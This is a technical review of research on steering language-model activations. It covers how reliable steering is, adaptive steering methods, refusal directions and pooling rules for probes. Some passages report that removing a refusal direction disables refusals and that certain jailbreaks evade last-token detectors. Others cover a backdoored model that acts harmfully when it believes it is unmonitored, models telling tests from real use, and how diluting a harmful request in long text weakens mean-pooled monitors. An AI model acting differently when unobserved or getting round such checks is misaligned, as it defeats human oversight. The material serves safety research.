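Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation compares whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether the same individual questions were anti-steerable in both models.

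### Directional agreement as a predictor

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation differences explain which datasets are hard to steer. They used the same 36 datasets and model as the thesis, which extends their work. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and measured the change in the logit difference on 500 other questions.

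Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions. The share of these "anti-steerable" questions ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Datasets whose activation differences pointed in more similar directions had larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

Separability along the steering vector was also a good predictor. Braun and colleagues projected the activations for wanted and unwanted answers onto the line through their two means, and calculated

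d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. In datasets that were easy to steer, the two groups formed tight and separate clusters. This is not independent confirmation of the result on directional agreement, because both measures come from the same activations and correlate with each other.

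Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, using combinations of an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across these formats, but their average performance was similar. The anti-steerable share was between 29% and 43% for every format.

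Results in the thesis complicate the explanation, because prompts with instructions produced activation differences that agreed much more closely, yet the resulting vectors did not steer more reliably. With some of these formats, the mean of 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full mean in most datasets. Agreement probably rose without improving steering because all the pairs in a dataset shared the same two instructions, so the contrast between those instructions appeared in every difference and survived averaging. High agreement may therefore reflect how the researcher wrote the prompts rather than how the model represents the behaviour.

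Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations between formats were above 0.8. For single questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. A question that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond normally to another vector for the same behaviour. Anti-steerability then depends on both the input and the vector, as the product gᵢ·v implies.

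### Limits of the evidence

The figure of one third comes from testing a single 7-billion-parameter model, which Meta released in 2023, on questions with only two possible answers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They expect similar results for other models and for other methods that add a constant vector, but they have not shown this. They are less sure about methods that also transform the activation.

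Agreement correlates with reliability across 36 datasets, but Braun suggests that both may result from a common cause, a consistent linear representation of the behaviour. Testing this would require changing how a model represents a behaviour, for instance during training. The results with instruction prompts already show that raising agreement isn't enough to make steering reliable.

The anti-steerable share is also a poor measure of how strong the reversals are. It counts any fall in the logit difference, however small, even if the model's answer stays the same. If the effects follow a bell curve, the share depends only on their mean divided by their standard deviation. A share of one third corresponds to a ratio of 0.43, and a share of one half to a mean of zero. A vector that does almost nothing would therefore lower the logit difference on about half of the questions by chance. Its share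 would be the same as that of a vector that strongly raises the logit difference on half of the questions and strongly lowers it on the rest.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses "anti-steerable" for the weaker problem, where steering at ordinary strengths doesn't meaningfully shift the logit difference. About a quarter of its prompts fit this definition, but because the definition is different, this figure isn't measuring the same thing as the one-third figure. Raising the strength to 8 almost always produced a shift, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

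### Steering as a shift in belief

Unequal effects don't always require different directions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering adds a constant to the log-odds of a behaviour, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence. They describe this as changing the model's prior belief in a concept, such as a persona. The change in probability then depends on where the model starts. If a vector adds 2 to the log-odds, the effects are:

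| Probability before steering | Probability after steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

One vector can thus look powerful on an undecided input and useless on one where the model is already nearly certain.

Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. If a prompt contains N earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, Bigelow and colleagues write the log-odds as

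aβ + b + γN^(1−α)

where β is the steering strength, b is the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The model becomes more likely than not to answer in character when this sum passes zero. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, that takes 36 examples without steering. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number to 16. A small change in either the vector or the prompt can therefore flip the behaviour if the model is near the threshold.

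The main tests of the formula used Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples and five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. The formula holds only within a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

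This account explains why steering affects some inputs more than others, but not why it has the opposite effect on some. It assumes that gᵢ·v is the same for every input, so the log-odds always shift by the same amount and in the same direction. It also can't explain the variation that Tan and Braun found, because they measured logit differences. On a question with two possible answers, the logit difference is the log-odds, so the formula predicts the same change on every question.

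The high correlation is also consistent with those findings. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to average probabilities and note that it describes averages better than it describes the raw data. If the shift varied between inputs, the average would still form an S-shaped curve, but a less steep one.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to predict steering success without fully testing every setting. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. The predictor is the share of prompts for which this produces the correct next word, and it requires no training.

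Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. For example, the continent a place belongs to was easy to steer, but whether a number is odd or even was not. On factual questions in Gemma 2 2B, steering at the middle layer had no effect, although a small neural network could already predict the answer from the activations there.

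Billa explains this by noting that near the end of the model, the output is an approximately linear function of the activation. The gradient gᵢ is then nearly the same for every input, so a vector that points along it should help on all of them. At earlier layers, the remaining computation can change the vector's effect from one input to the next. The method predicts which concepts and layers will work on average, but not which individual inputs steering will fail on. It also applies only to single-token answers.

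Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, make predictions for individual prompts and for free text. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring peer. They used 50 prompts and many steering strengths, which produced 1.4 million responses. Another language model judged whether each response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. It labelled failures under-steered if the concept was missing and over-steered if the text was incoherent.

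Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. These figures average over all the steering strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength. The best strength differed greatly between concepts and less so between prompts. Simple text features, such as emojis and capital letters, were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 9% to 12%.

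Fan and colleagues generate the first few tokens with steering, then run the same tokens through the model without it. The difference between the two sets of activations shows how the later layers transformed the steering vector. A classifier based on decision trees uses measurements of this difference to predict under-steering, success or over-steering.

The classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the useful information. The direction the activations moved mattered more than how far they moved, as one would expect if steering succeeds only where the later layers preserve the intended change.

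When the classifier misjudged a successful case, it usually predicted under-steering. It is still useful for choosing a strength, because trying its 20 most promising strengths for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. But the labels do not separate weak effects from reversed ones, so a response in which the vector pushed the model away from the concept would count as under-steered.

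### Newer and larger models

The evidence on whether larger models are harder to steer is mixed. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports an informal attempt to steer Gemma 3 models of different sizes into misidentifying the caracara, a kind of falcon, as an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the false answer. The steering vector came from a single pair of sentences, so the test doesn't show how averaged vectors behave. The post also suggests that large models may store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make it unusually hard to steer them toward a false answer.

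*Look Before You Steer* (2026) suggests the opposite. It steered Gemma 2 models with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions from a model's activations, and measured the effect on refusals. At layer 20, 12 of 100 features failed to reach the target effect at any tested strength in the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model. However, layer 20 is near the end of the smaller model's 26 layers and about halfway through the larger model's 42. The smaller model's failure rate rose to 27% at layer 22, so depth may explain some of the gap.

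Billa compared five models from the Pythia family, which differ mainly in size. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no further gain above 2.8 billion.

None of these comparisons measures how many inputs move in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues counted these anti-steerable inputs in two models, the larger of which had 14 billion parameters. The share could be higher or lower in the much larger models now in use.

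## Concepts spread over several clusters, and steering that adapts to the input

Some steering methods replace the single vector with several, or with a rule that computes a different change for each input. These methods could help when the examples of a concept form separate clusters, because the mean of all the examples may not resemble any one cluster.

### Where the mean lands

Suppose the activations without a property all lie at (0, 0), while those with it form two equally large clusters at (4, 3) and (4, −3). The difference of means is (4, 0). Adding it to an activation at (0, 0) gives (4, 0), which is 3 units from both clusters, in a region that contains no examples. If 90% of the examples with the property are in the upper cluster, the difference of means becomes (4, 2.4). The steered activation is then 0.6 units from the upper cluster and 5.4 units from the lower one.

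Clusters don't always cause this problem. Suppose the activations for truthful answers about medicine and law lie at (4, 0) and (4, 6), and those for untruthful answers lie at (0, 0) and (0, 6). The activations form clusters by topic, but the activation difference is (4, 0) for both topics, so one vector is enough. A single vector fails only if the activation differences vary, and a plot of the activations can't show whether they do.

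For each question, *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) subtracts the mean activation over several untruthful answers from the mean over several truthful ones. It then clusters these differences with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Each cluster has its own probes. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead sorts questions into four clusters by meaning and stores a steering vector for each cluster, indexed by the average embedding of its questions.

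### How IDEEA chooses a direction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, cluster the activations with and without the property separately. Like ITI, their method changes the outputs of selected attention heads. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled examples, such as true and false answers, and record each head's output at the last token. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes, as ITI does.
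2. At each of these heads, use K-means to divide the positive activations into n clusters and the negative ones into another n. Wang and colleagues tried values of n from 2 to 6.
3. Match each negative cluster with a different positive cluster, and subtract the negative centre from the positive one to get a direction. Of all possible matchings, keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity to each other.
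4. As the model generates text, use the head's current activation to choose one of the n directions.
5. Add that direction to the head's output, scaled by the steering strength and by how much the head's activations normally vary.

With six clusters on each side there are 6! = 720 possible matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all.

For example, if the negative centres are at (0, 0) and (0, 6) and the positive centres are at (4, 1) and (3, 8), matching them in that order gives the directions (4, 1) and (3, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.94. The other matching gives (3, 8) and (4, −5), with a similarity of −0.51, so IDEEA keeps the first matching.

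Wang and colleagues tested two rules for step 4. The nearest-cluster rule uses the direction attached to the positive or negative centre closest to the current activation. The min-perp rule uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so that steering changes the activation's direction as little as possible. The two rules can give different results for the same activation. For an activation at (4, 2), the nearest-cluster rule selects (4, 1) because the nearest centre is (4, 1). The min-perp rule selects (3, 2) because its perpendicular component is 0.45, compared with 0.89 for (4, 1).

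The directions in every matching have the same average, which is the mean of the positive centres minus the mean of the negative ones. If the clusters are the same size, this average is the ordinary difference of means. IDEEA's directions therefore vary around the usual steering vector, and step 3 keeps those variations small.

One weakness is that matched clusters may not contain the same questions, so the difference between their centres can include a difference in topic. The topic difference would largely cancel in a contrast pair.

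### Results on TruthfulQA

Wang and colleagues tested IDEEA on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted the directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. Two language models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The main score is the share of answers that were both, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" would get a perfect score on truthfulness alone.

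On average, IDEEA improved this score by 34.2% over the unsteered model with the min-perp rule and by 28.5% with the nearest-cluster rule. The gains were 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. The strongest of the earlier methods was spectral editing of activations (SEA), with 17.4%. The scores for the min-perp rule and the earlier methods were:

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
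|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 51% | 76% | 87% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 75% | 75% | 84% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 81% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 68% | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 77% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 46% | 29% | 27% | 57% |

The average gains depend heavily on Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a very low start. Without that model, the average gain is about 20% for the min-perp rule and 21% for SEA. Wang and colleagues count IDEEA as the best method on four of the six models, but they use the better of its two variants for each model. In the table, min-perp, SEA and ITI each lead on two models.

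The comparison with ITI is the most informative because both methods add directions to attention heads. The min-perp rule averaged 75% across the six models, compared with 66% for ITI. This is good evidence that choosing among several directions can improve on using a single one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering with a single direction tends to push models into refusing, because refusing is an easy way to be truthful. But on Llama 2 7B, ITI slightly reduced refusals, from 37% of questions without steering to 31%. ITI's score fell because other uninformative answers rose from less than 1% of all answers to about 14%. Refusals fell to 8% under both the min-perp rule and SEA, and SEA produced fewer uninformative answers overall (11% against 15%).

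They also plotted the activations of one head in Llama 2 7B. The positive activations had several peaks, and moving the negative ones along two directions covered these peaks better than moving them along one. This is weak evidence for the method, because each direction runs from the centre of a negative cluster to the centre of a positive one, so better overlap is almost guaranteed on the data used to find the clusters.

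The advantage over ITI varied on other tasks with Llama 3 8B. The min-perp rule turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 51% of the time, compared with 37% for ITI. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the min-perp rule and ITI both produced safe responses 79% of the time, and the nearest-cluster rule did so 85% of the time. In a game about dividing money, the nearest-cluster rule raised the targeted social traits by an average of 292%, compared with 269% for ITI.

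### One matrix can produce different shifts

*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes SEA, a method that projects activations to keep the directions that covary most with positive examples, such as truthful answers, and reduce those that covary with negative ones. SEA seems to contradict the case for adapting steering to each input, because it applies the same projection to every input.

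But the same projection changes different activations by different amounts. Suppose it halves the second number of every activation and leaves the first alone. It turns (2, 6) into (2, 3), a shift of (0, −3), and (2, −4) into (2, −2), a shift of (0, 2). A steering vector would add the same shift to both.

SEA's results therefore show that a method can adapt to the input without clusters, not that a constant vector is enough. SEA edits the residual stream, often at several layers, while IDEEA changes individual heads, so comparing the two can't isolate how much the form of adaptation matters.

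### Varying only the strength

A simpler option is to keep one direction and adjust how far to move along it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute the strength from the activation itself. Their method (CLAS) replaces h with

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

where d is the steering vector, and c and c₀ are learned separately at each layer. If c·h + c₀ is negative, the method moves the activation backwards along d. It could therefore correct an anti-steerable input without needing a second direction.

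Hsu and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained c and c₀ to make example completions of ten prompts more probable. They tested CLAS on 11 tasks in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. With difference-of-means directions, average accuracy was 67% at a fixed steering strength and 76% with CLAS.

The benefit depended on the task. With directions from another type of probe, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics and from 59% to 94% on avoiding repetition. Accuracy changed little for positive sentiment (86% to 88%) and refusing unsafe requests (95.0% to 94.5%), and it fell from 82% to 77% for writing with overly complex vocabulary. A fixed strength already worked well on these last three tasks.

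Some of CLAS's improvement over the fixed method may not come from adapting to the input. In the main comparison, the fixed method uses one strength for every layer and selects it from a grid, while CLAS learns separate values for each layer by gradient descent. Hsu and colleagues also tested DSAS, an earlier method in which a probe at each layer controls the steering strength, and found that it did about as well as a fixed strength.

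CLAS worked fairly well even with random directions. Its average accuracy with them was 62%, close to the 66% that directions from trained probes achieved at a fixed strength. Random directions at a fixed strength averaged 29%. Much of the steering can evidently come from the learned strengths, which makes CLAS partly a small form of fine-tuning.

CLAS can also steer in opposite directions within one response, which a single vector at a fixed strength can't do. In one example, the model filled in two fields of a structured document, and CLAS made the sentiment of one more positive and the other more negative.

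### Regions instead of points

A mean reduces a set of activations to one point. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, represent the set as an ellipsoid, which also records how widely the activations spread in each direction. If R is the average of the products hhᵀ over the examples, the conceptor is the matrix

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α, the aperture, controls how much variation the conceptor lets through. Steering replaces h with βCh, where β is again a strength.

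C multiplies the activation along each axis of the ellipsoid by λ/(λ + α⁻²), where λ is the average squared size of the examples along that axis. With α = 1, it keeps 90% of the activation along an axis where λ = 9, 50% where λ = 1 and 9% where λ = 0.1, so steering suppresses the parts of the activation that are usually small in the examples.

Postmus and Abreu compared conceptors with added vectors on simple word tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The ordinary vector was the mean activation over prompts that demonstrate the task. It reached 32% accuracy on naming a country's capital, compared with 82% for the conceptor, and 21% on antonyms, compared with 52%. A mean-centred vector is a better comparison because it removes a general average activation, which makes it closer to a difference of means. The conceptor still clearly outperformed this vector, which reached 64% on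 capitals and 31% on antonyms.

These tasks have one-word answers, so the results may not extend to behaviours such as honesty. An ellipsoid also doesn't separate clusters. If the examples cluster around (4, 3) and (4, −3), the ellipsoid covers both clusters and the empty space between them.

### One refusal direction or several

The best evidence for a single direction comes from refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed difference-of-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and selected the most effective one for each model. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned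 Languages* (2025) extends the argument to many languages.

Other directions can also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures with positive weights all affect refusal. These mixtures form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

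A cone of directions that increase refusal can come from a single mechanism. Suppose refusal depends on a single gradient, g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5. Adding a vector of length 1 along any of the five axes raises the refusal score by 0.45, and any mixture with positive weights raises it too. These directions form a five-dimensional cone, but the later layers respond only to the component along g.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Perpendicular directions often failed because later layers mixed their effects. The researchers still found several independent directions that affected refusal, each generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect. These results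 are better evidence for separate mechanisms, though the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target responses.

Neither result shows that different requests use different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

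These similarities are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the mean for the same pool of harmless prompts. If three group means are equally far from one another, the directions from one to the other two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if those two groups share nothing related to refusal.

Adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it isn't human. But at the main strength tested in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for refusal rates to differ. Joad and colleagues report the same overall trade-off at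 lower strengths, with some directions taking effect more gradually.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single category stopped at most 14% of refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction computed from prompts in all 11 categories stopped 81%. Removing the mixed direction stopped 70% and 87% of refusals in the other two models.

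Here the broadest average worked best. This makes sense if the directions share a common part and their other parts are unrelated. If the common part accounts for half of each direction's squared length, a single direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the common part, and the average of 11 directions has 0.96. Using a sparse autoencoder, Joad and colleagues also found a shared core of features, along with many features specific to a topic or style.

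### Vectors from a single example

If one direction works on many inputs, a single example may be enough to find it. The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes training steering vectors on one prompt to raise or lower the probability of a chosen response. One test used a model that had learned to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied nobody was monitoring it.

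The best vector came from one prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the test prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of the other test prompts. An earlier attempt with CAA, also using only prompts on which the model behaved well, failed because its vector led to harmful choices whether the researchers added or subtracted it.

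This case favours a single direction because the model's training had tied one kind of choice to one condition. The results also varied with the training example. For refusal in Gemma 2 2B, only 3 of 24 vectors worked on more than 70% of test requests, although the best worked on 97%. One example can therefore be enough to produce a vector that works, but researchers need other examples to test it.

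Steering vectors found by optimisation can generalise even if activation differences form several clusters. Optimisation selects a direction for its effect on the output, so it succeeds when the gradients gᵢ are similar across inputs, whereas averaging depends on how the activations differ.

### The cost of adaptation

A method that adapts to the input has more numbers to estimate. In a model with 32 attention heads per layer and 4,096 numbers in each activation, the counts for one layer are:

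| Method | What varies with the input | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Nothing | 4,096 |
| CLAS | Strength | 8,193 |
| IDEEA with five clusters, at every head | Direction | 40,960 |
| Conceptor | Strength and direction | About 8.4 million |

Across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS learns about 131,000 numbers for the strengths alone, from ten completions. A conceptor also needs many examples, because with 100 examples, R has at most 100 axes with any variation, so C sets the activation to zero along at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions. Postmus and Abreu list the need for more data as a limitation.

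Dividing the data into clusters also makes each direction noisier. Suppose there are k equally common groups, and the true activation difference of each group lies a distance δ from the overall mean. If unrelated variation adds a vector of length s to each of N pairs, the expected squared error for a given group is δ² + s²/N with a single vector, and ks²/N with a separate vector for the group. Separate vectors are better when

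δ² > (k − 1)s²/N

With five groups and s = 3, the groups have to be more than 0.38 from the mean when there are 250 pairs, but 0.12 is enough when there are 2,500.

This assumes that the method always picks the right group. With two groups, picking the wrong one gives a vector 2δ from the right one, with four times the squared error of the mean. Even without noise, the method has to choose correctly more than 75% of the time to beat the mean. IDEEA's choice is harder still, because steering at early layers changes the activations that later heads receive. Wang and colleagues note that the clusters at those heads may no longer fit the changed activations.

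The clusters may not be real either, because k-means always returns the requested number of clusters. Similarly, aligning EEG trials to their highest points always produces a peak. If the activations follow a single bell curve along one dimension, dividing them into two clusters puts the centres about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. More data makes the estimates of these positions more precise but doesn't bring the centres together.

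IDEEA's gains on new questions suggest that its directions contain more than noise. But versions with fewer restrictions did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests. One version dropped the matching and used the nearest positive and nearest negative centre, which allows 36 directions instead of 6 when there are six clusters on each side. It averaged 70%, compared with about 73% for the nearest-cluster rule. Another version also chose the number of clusters automatically at each head, and averaged 66%, the same as ITI with its single direction.

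## When the signal appears at different tokens and layers

Detectors and steering vectors usually use activations from one layer, taken either at a fixed token or as an average over all tokens. If the signal appears at different tokens or layers in different inputs, reading from a fixed token and layer misses it in some of them, much as latency jitter flattens an event-related potential (ERP) measured at a fixed time. Averaging over all tokens captures the layer's signal at whichever token it appears, but dilutes it with the tokens that lack it.

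### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models wrap each user message in a template, which adds fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the model's reply begins. The last token of the user's instruction is therefore a few positions before the last token of the whole prompt. The activations at both positions can reflect the full instruction, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that they carry different information.

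They located one cluster of activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the refused harmful cluster. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the accepted harmless cluster. Harmless instructions that the model had refused showed the opposite pattern. So the last instruction token reflects whether the instruction is harmful, while the last prompt token reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

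The range of useful token positions is narrow. In a blog post with the same title, the researchers report that among neighbouring tokens, only the last instruction token separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. Removing the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so a detector that reads the last token of the prompt may miss them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters and tested it on successful jailbreaks. For Qwen2, it caught 75% of those that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

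They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because answering "Certainly" is so different from refusing. The second result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the judgement unchanged. That direction promotes words that models use to refuse, and "No" may be one of them, so steering along it could hide a change in judgement.

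### Evaluation awareness at the last token

Some models can distinguish tests from real use, which could make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour in use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates the two in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took the difference of means at the last token across 16 contrast pairs, with one side of each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to separate real user conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

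Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to 0.5, or chance, in the rest. Averaging the scores over all tokens recovered a signal in the middle layers. A researcher who checked only the last token in those layers would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the difference. In the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, so the direction ranked more pairs of prompts incorrectly than correctly.

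These results don't show that the signal is awareness of being tested, because user conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions did not separate the two in the same way, but a direction could still pick up one of these differences. This is especially likely in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing.

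They also checked whether the models mentioned being tested. Another language model rated 3,000 answers per model from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0. The probe's scores hardly predicted these ratings, with rank correlations below 0.19. But if only 5% of answers are rated above 0, all with the same rating, even a probe that ranks them perfectly has a correlation of about 0.38. Random directions did about as well as the probe in most models, which is better evidence that the link is weak. Steering towards the evaluation side still raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

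### Variation between layers

Layers run one after another, so the layer at which a concept appears is a closer match to EEG latency than its position in the text. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measured how well activations separated seven concepts, such as sentiment, negation and certainty, at every layer of 35 models. Separation often peaked at several depths, though some of the weaker peaks may be noise because the method applies no significance threshold. The results did not support Henry's prediction that interventions would work best in the middle of the region where a concept forms.

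Early work on steering found less variation. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was very consistent across datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat throughout. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports much more variation between behaviours. It uses vectors restricted to directions of low curvature, along which the effect of steering stays close to proportional to its strength. The table gives the best layer, with the share of anti-steerable inputs at that layer in brackets:

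| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Choosing a layer for each behaviour isn't enough to prevent reversals, since at least half of the inputs were anti-steerable in six of the twelve cases.

The best layer to steer also varies between inputs. In *Where to Steer* (2026), it was on average 3.8 layers away from the usual fixed layer in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Using the best layer for each input increased steerability by an average of 55%. These layers were chosen with hindsight, and the fixed layer was one of the options, so the gain could not be negative. A method that has to predict the best layer for a new input would gain less.

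### Pooling rules

Pooling is the rule that turns many token positions into one value. Let hⱼ be the activation at token j of a text with n tokens, and let sⱼ = w·hⱼ be its score along a probe's direction w. The main rules are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sⱼ |
| Maximum | max sⱼ |
| Softmax | Σ exp(sⱼ/φ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ/φ) |
| Attention | Σ exp(q·hⱼ)·(v·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ) |
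| Rolling window | the highest mean of m neighbouring scores |
| Moving average | max Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| MultiMax | Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ·hⱼ) |

Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the temperature φ controls how much more. Attention pooling learns a direction q, which sets each token's weight, and a direction v, which gives its score. MultiMax learns several directions vₖ, takes the highest token score along each, and adds these scores.

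Suppose six tokens have scores of 0, 1, 5, 3, 0 and 0. The last score is 0, the mean is 1.5 and the maximum is 5. A rolling mean over two tokens peaks at 4, and an exponential moving average with α = 0.5 peaks at about 2.9.

### How the signal gets diluted

Suppose 20 tokens in a harmful text each have a score 3 standard deviations above the noise, and the noise is independent from token to token. In a text of n tokens, these tokens raise the mean score by 20 × 3/n = 60/n. The mean's noise has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so harmful and harmless texts are 60/√n standard deviations apart. The gap is 6 in a text of 100 tokens, where the two groups hardly overlap, but only 0.6 in a text of 10,000, which gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

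It is optimistic to assume that the noise is independent across tokens. A technical topic might raise the scores of all tokens in a text, and averaging doesn't remove that shared shift. If the shift varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the separation falls from 4.2 at 100 tokens to 0.06 at 10,000.

The result also depends on how the amount of signal grows with text length. If a fixed fraction f of the tokens carries the signal, the separation is 3f√n, which increases with length. Mean pooling therefore works for properties of a whole text, such as its tone, but not for a single harmful request in a long document.

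The maximum avoids dilution, but its value on harmless text rises with length. The chance that one token's noise exceeds x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the highest of n tokens is near the point where n·exp(−x²/2) = 1, which is

x = √(2 ln n)

This gives 3.0 for 100 tokens, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. The exact averages are slightly lower: 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens would flag 63% of those with 10,000 tokens and nearly all of those with a million.

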